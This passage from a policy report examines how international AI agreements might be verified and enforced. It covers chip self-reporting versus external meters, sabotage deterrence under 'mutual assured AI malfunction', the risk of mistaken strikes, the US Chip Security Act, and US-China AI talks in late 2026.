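The chip's maker could be dishonest as well. China and the United States would each have good reason to suspect a chip made in the other country if its built-in software reported to inspectors. Meters and taps outside the chip partly avoid this problem, since each side can examine them or build its own. Kimpson and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a detector that relied on the chips' own readings recognised training 98 per cent of the time, but only 43 to 87 per cent of the time on the hardest workloads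 once the operator disguised them. An outside meter is harder to falsify, but the operator can still disguise the work.

MIRI argues that a country that wants to stay in a treaty while breaking it has to evade every check, including any that inspectors add later. It can't block the inspectors or cut the cables, because others would treat that as an admission of cheating. Inspectors have this advantage only as long as the country thinks the treaty is worth keeping.

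### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A state that can't reach an agreement might threaten its rival instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that no great power would let another gain lasting dominance through AI. A state that saw a rival getting close could sabotage the project. It might first use cyberattacks to spoil a training run and, if that failed, bomb the data centres. If every state expects such sabotage, the threat should deter them all from trying for dominance. The paper calls the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

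Data centres are vulnerable to attack. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Iranian state media said that the one in Bahrain had supported American military and intelligence work. But Iran attacked during a war that had already begun, so the strikes don't show that a state would start a war to stop a training run.

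Deterrence of this kind requires each side to see the other's projects. As Teague and colleagues note, a state has to locate its rival's compute before threatening it. It also has to learn what the compute is for and how far the work has gone before the training ends, because bombs cannot destroy a model that somebody has copied elsewhere. Satellites can show where the largest sites are, but they reveal very little about the work inside.

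A mistaken attack would do far more harm than a mistaken inspection. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival has a project that would justify sabotage. Suppose also that an intelligence service would detect such a project 80 per cent of the time, and raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when there was none. After an alarm, the chance that the project exists is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47 per cent. A state that attacked after every alarm would therefore be wrong more than half the time. The United States made this kind of mistake when it invaded Iraq.

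The threat of attack may also make verification harder. A government that expects attacks on its large data centres has good reason to bury them, disguise them or spread the chips across more sites. It would also be less willing to give a rival a list of their locations. Treaties have provided for inspecting missiles even though they are military targets, but missile owners had other weapons to retaliate with. A country whose AI depended on a few buildings would take a bigger risk by disclosing where they are.

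Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider it far from clear that AI could give any country lasting dominance, since that would require making nuclear retaliation tolerable. They add that experts disagree widely about how likely preventive attacks are, with Hendrycks and his colleagues at the high end. But a rival might attack merely because it feared American dominance, so Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could become less threatening by making public promises that would hurt it if broken, building respect for other countries' sovereignty into its AI systems, or limiting what its hardware can do.

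They admit that such promises would be weak if everyone knew that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. An aggressive government could make the same promises and break them later, and a peaceful government could change its mind or lose an election. Restraint works better when the rival is unsure whether dominance is possible, because a little reassurance may then be enough to prevent an attack. This uncertainty seems closer to the real situation. A failed promise is also less dangerous than a mistaken air strike. However, neither side can learn what the other has built from reassurance, so it can't replace verification.

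### Chip-location law and government talks in late 2026

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to make sure that advanced AI chips have not reached forbidden destinations, above all China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking rules "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions. The dispute is probably more about cost and sales than about whether tracking is technically possible.

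In mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip security bills that the Senate might add to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examines the text that a House committee approved in March. Within a year of becoming law, the act would require exported chips to carry a "chip security mechanism". The Commerce Department could choose among several, including location signals and "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a smuggler can move the evidence before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, and Shavit's calculations also depend on choosing chips at random.

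Even a strict version of the bill would do only part of what a treaty needs. It would help the United States estimate how many American chips China has, but it would not cover chips that China makes itself or chips that smugglers have already delivered. China would also learn nothing about American data centres from it. The bill is meant to enforce export controls, which a government can do without giving its rival any information in return.

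After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Associated Press). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. Neither account mentions inspections, chip counts or limits on training.

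EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the talks were still expected. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted a channel for each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models, but neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The warnings would also depend on the sender's honesty, which verification is supposed to make unnecessary.

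Later that month, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Compliance would be very hard to check. Harack and colleagues rated rules for AI-enabled weapons as the least verifiable of all the agreements they studied, with only limited verification possible even after five years of work.
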